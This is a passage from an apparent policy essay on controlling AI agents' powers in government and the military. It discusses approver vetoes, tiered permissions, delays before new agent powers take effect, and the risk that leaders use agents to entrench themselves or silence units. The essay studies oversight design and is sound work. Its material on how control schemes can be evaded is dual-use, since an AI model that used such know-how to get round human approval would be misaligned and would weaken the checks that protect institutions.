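Giving approvers a veto can entrench whoever appointed them. For example, approvers chosen by a president who loses an election could refuse his successor's lawful orders. Staggered terms for approvers would help, as would letting the new legislature replace them after a delay. The outgoing president could also tighten dozens of tiers in his last week, since stricter treatment takes effect at once, but the 30-day limit on unconfirmed changes would contain this problem. The top tier should also stay small enough that a hostile approver can't stop a government from governing. Some entrenchment would remain, because any rule that hinders a coup also slows some legitimate changes.

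Approvers may also want what the leader wants. If his movement controls the ministry, the courts and the legislature, requiring a signature from each won't stop him. The scheme has to be in place before then, while rival parties still have a reason to agree on it. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders should support such protections if they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is more persuasive to politicians who expect to lose an election some day than to a leader who already controls the army.

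The last objection is that rivals without checks will act faster. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that policymakers may resist rules that bind only their own country, for fear of losing a strategic advantage. That fear is partly justified, because an enemy that can give its agents new powers in an afternoon may win a battle against an army that must wait 60 days to do the same.

The army can reduce this drawback by approving wartime tiers in peacetime, like the logistics agent's wartime spending limits. It could also let all the top-tier approvers together skip the delay for actions against a foreign enemy, with any such change expiring after a few days. That exception shouldn't cover actions against the army's own units at home or the country's institutions, because making a general wait 60 days for an easier way to silence a battalion near the capital gives a foreign rival almost no advantage.
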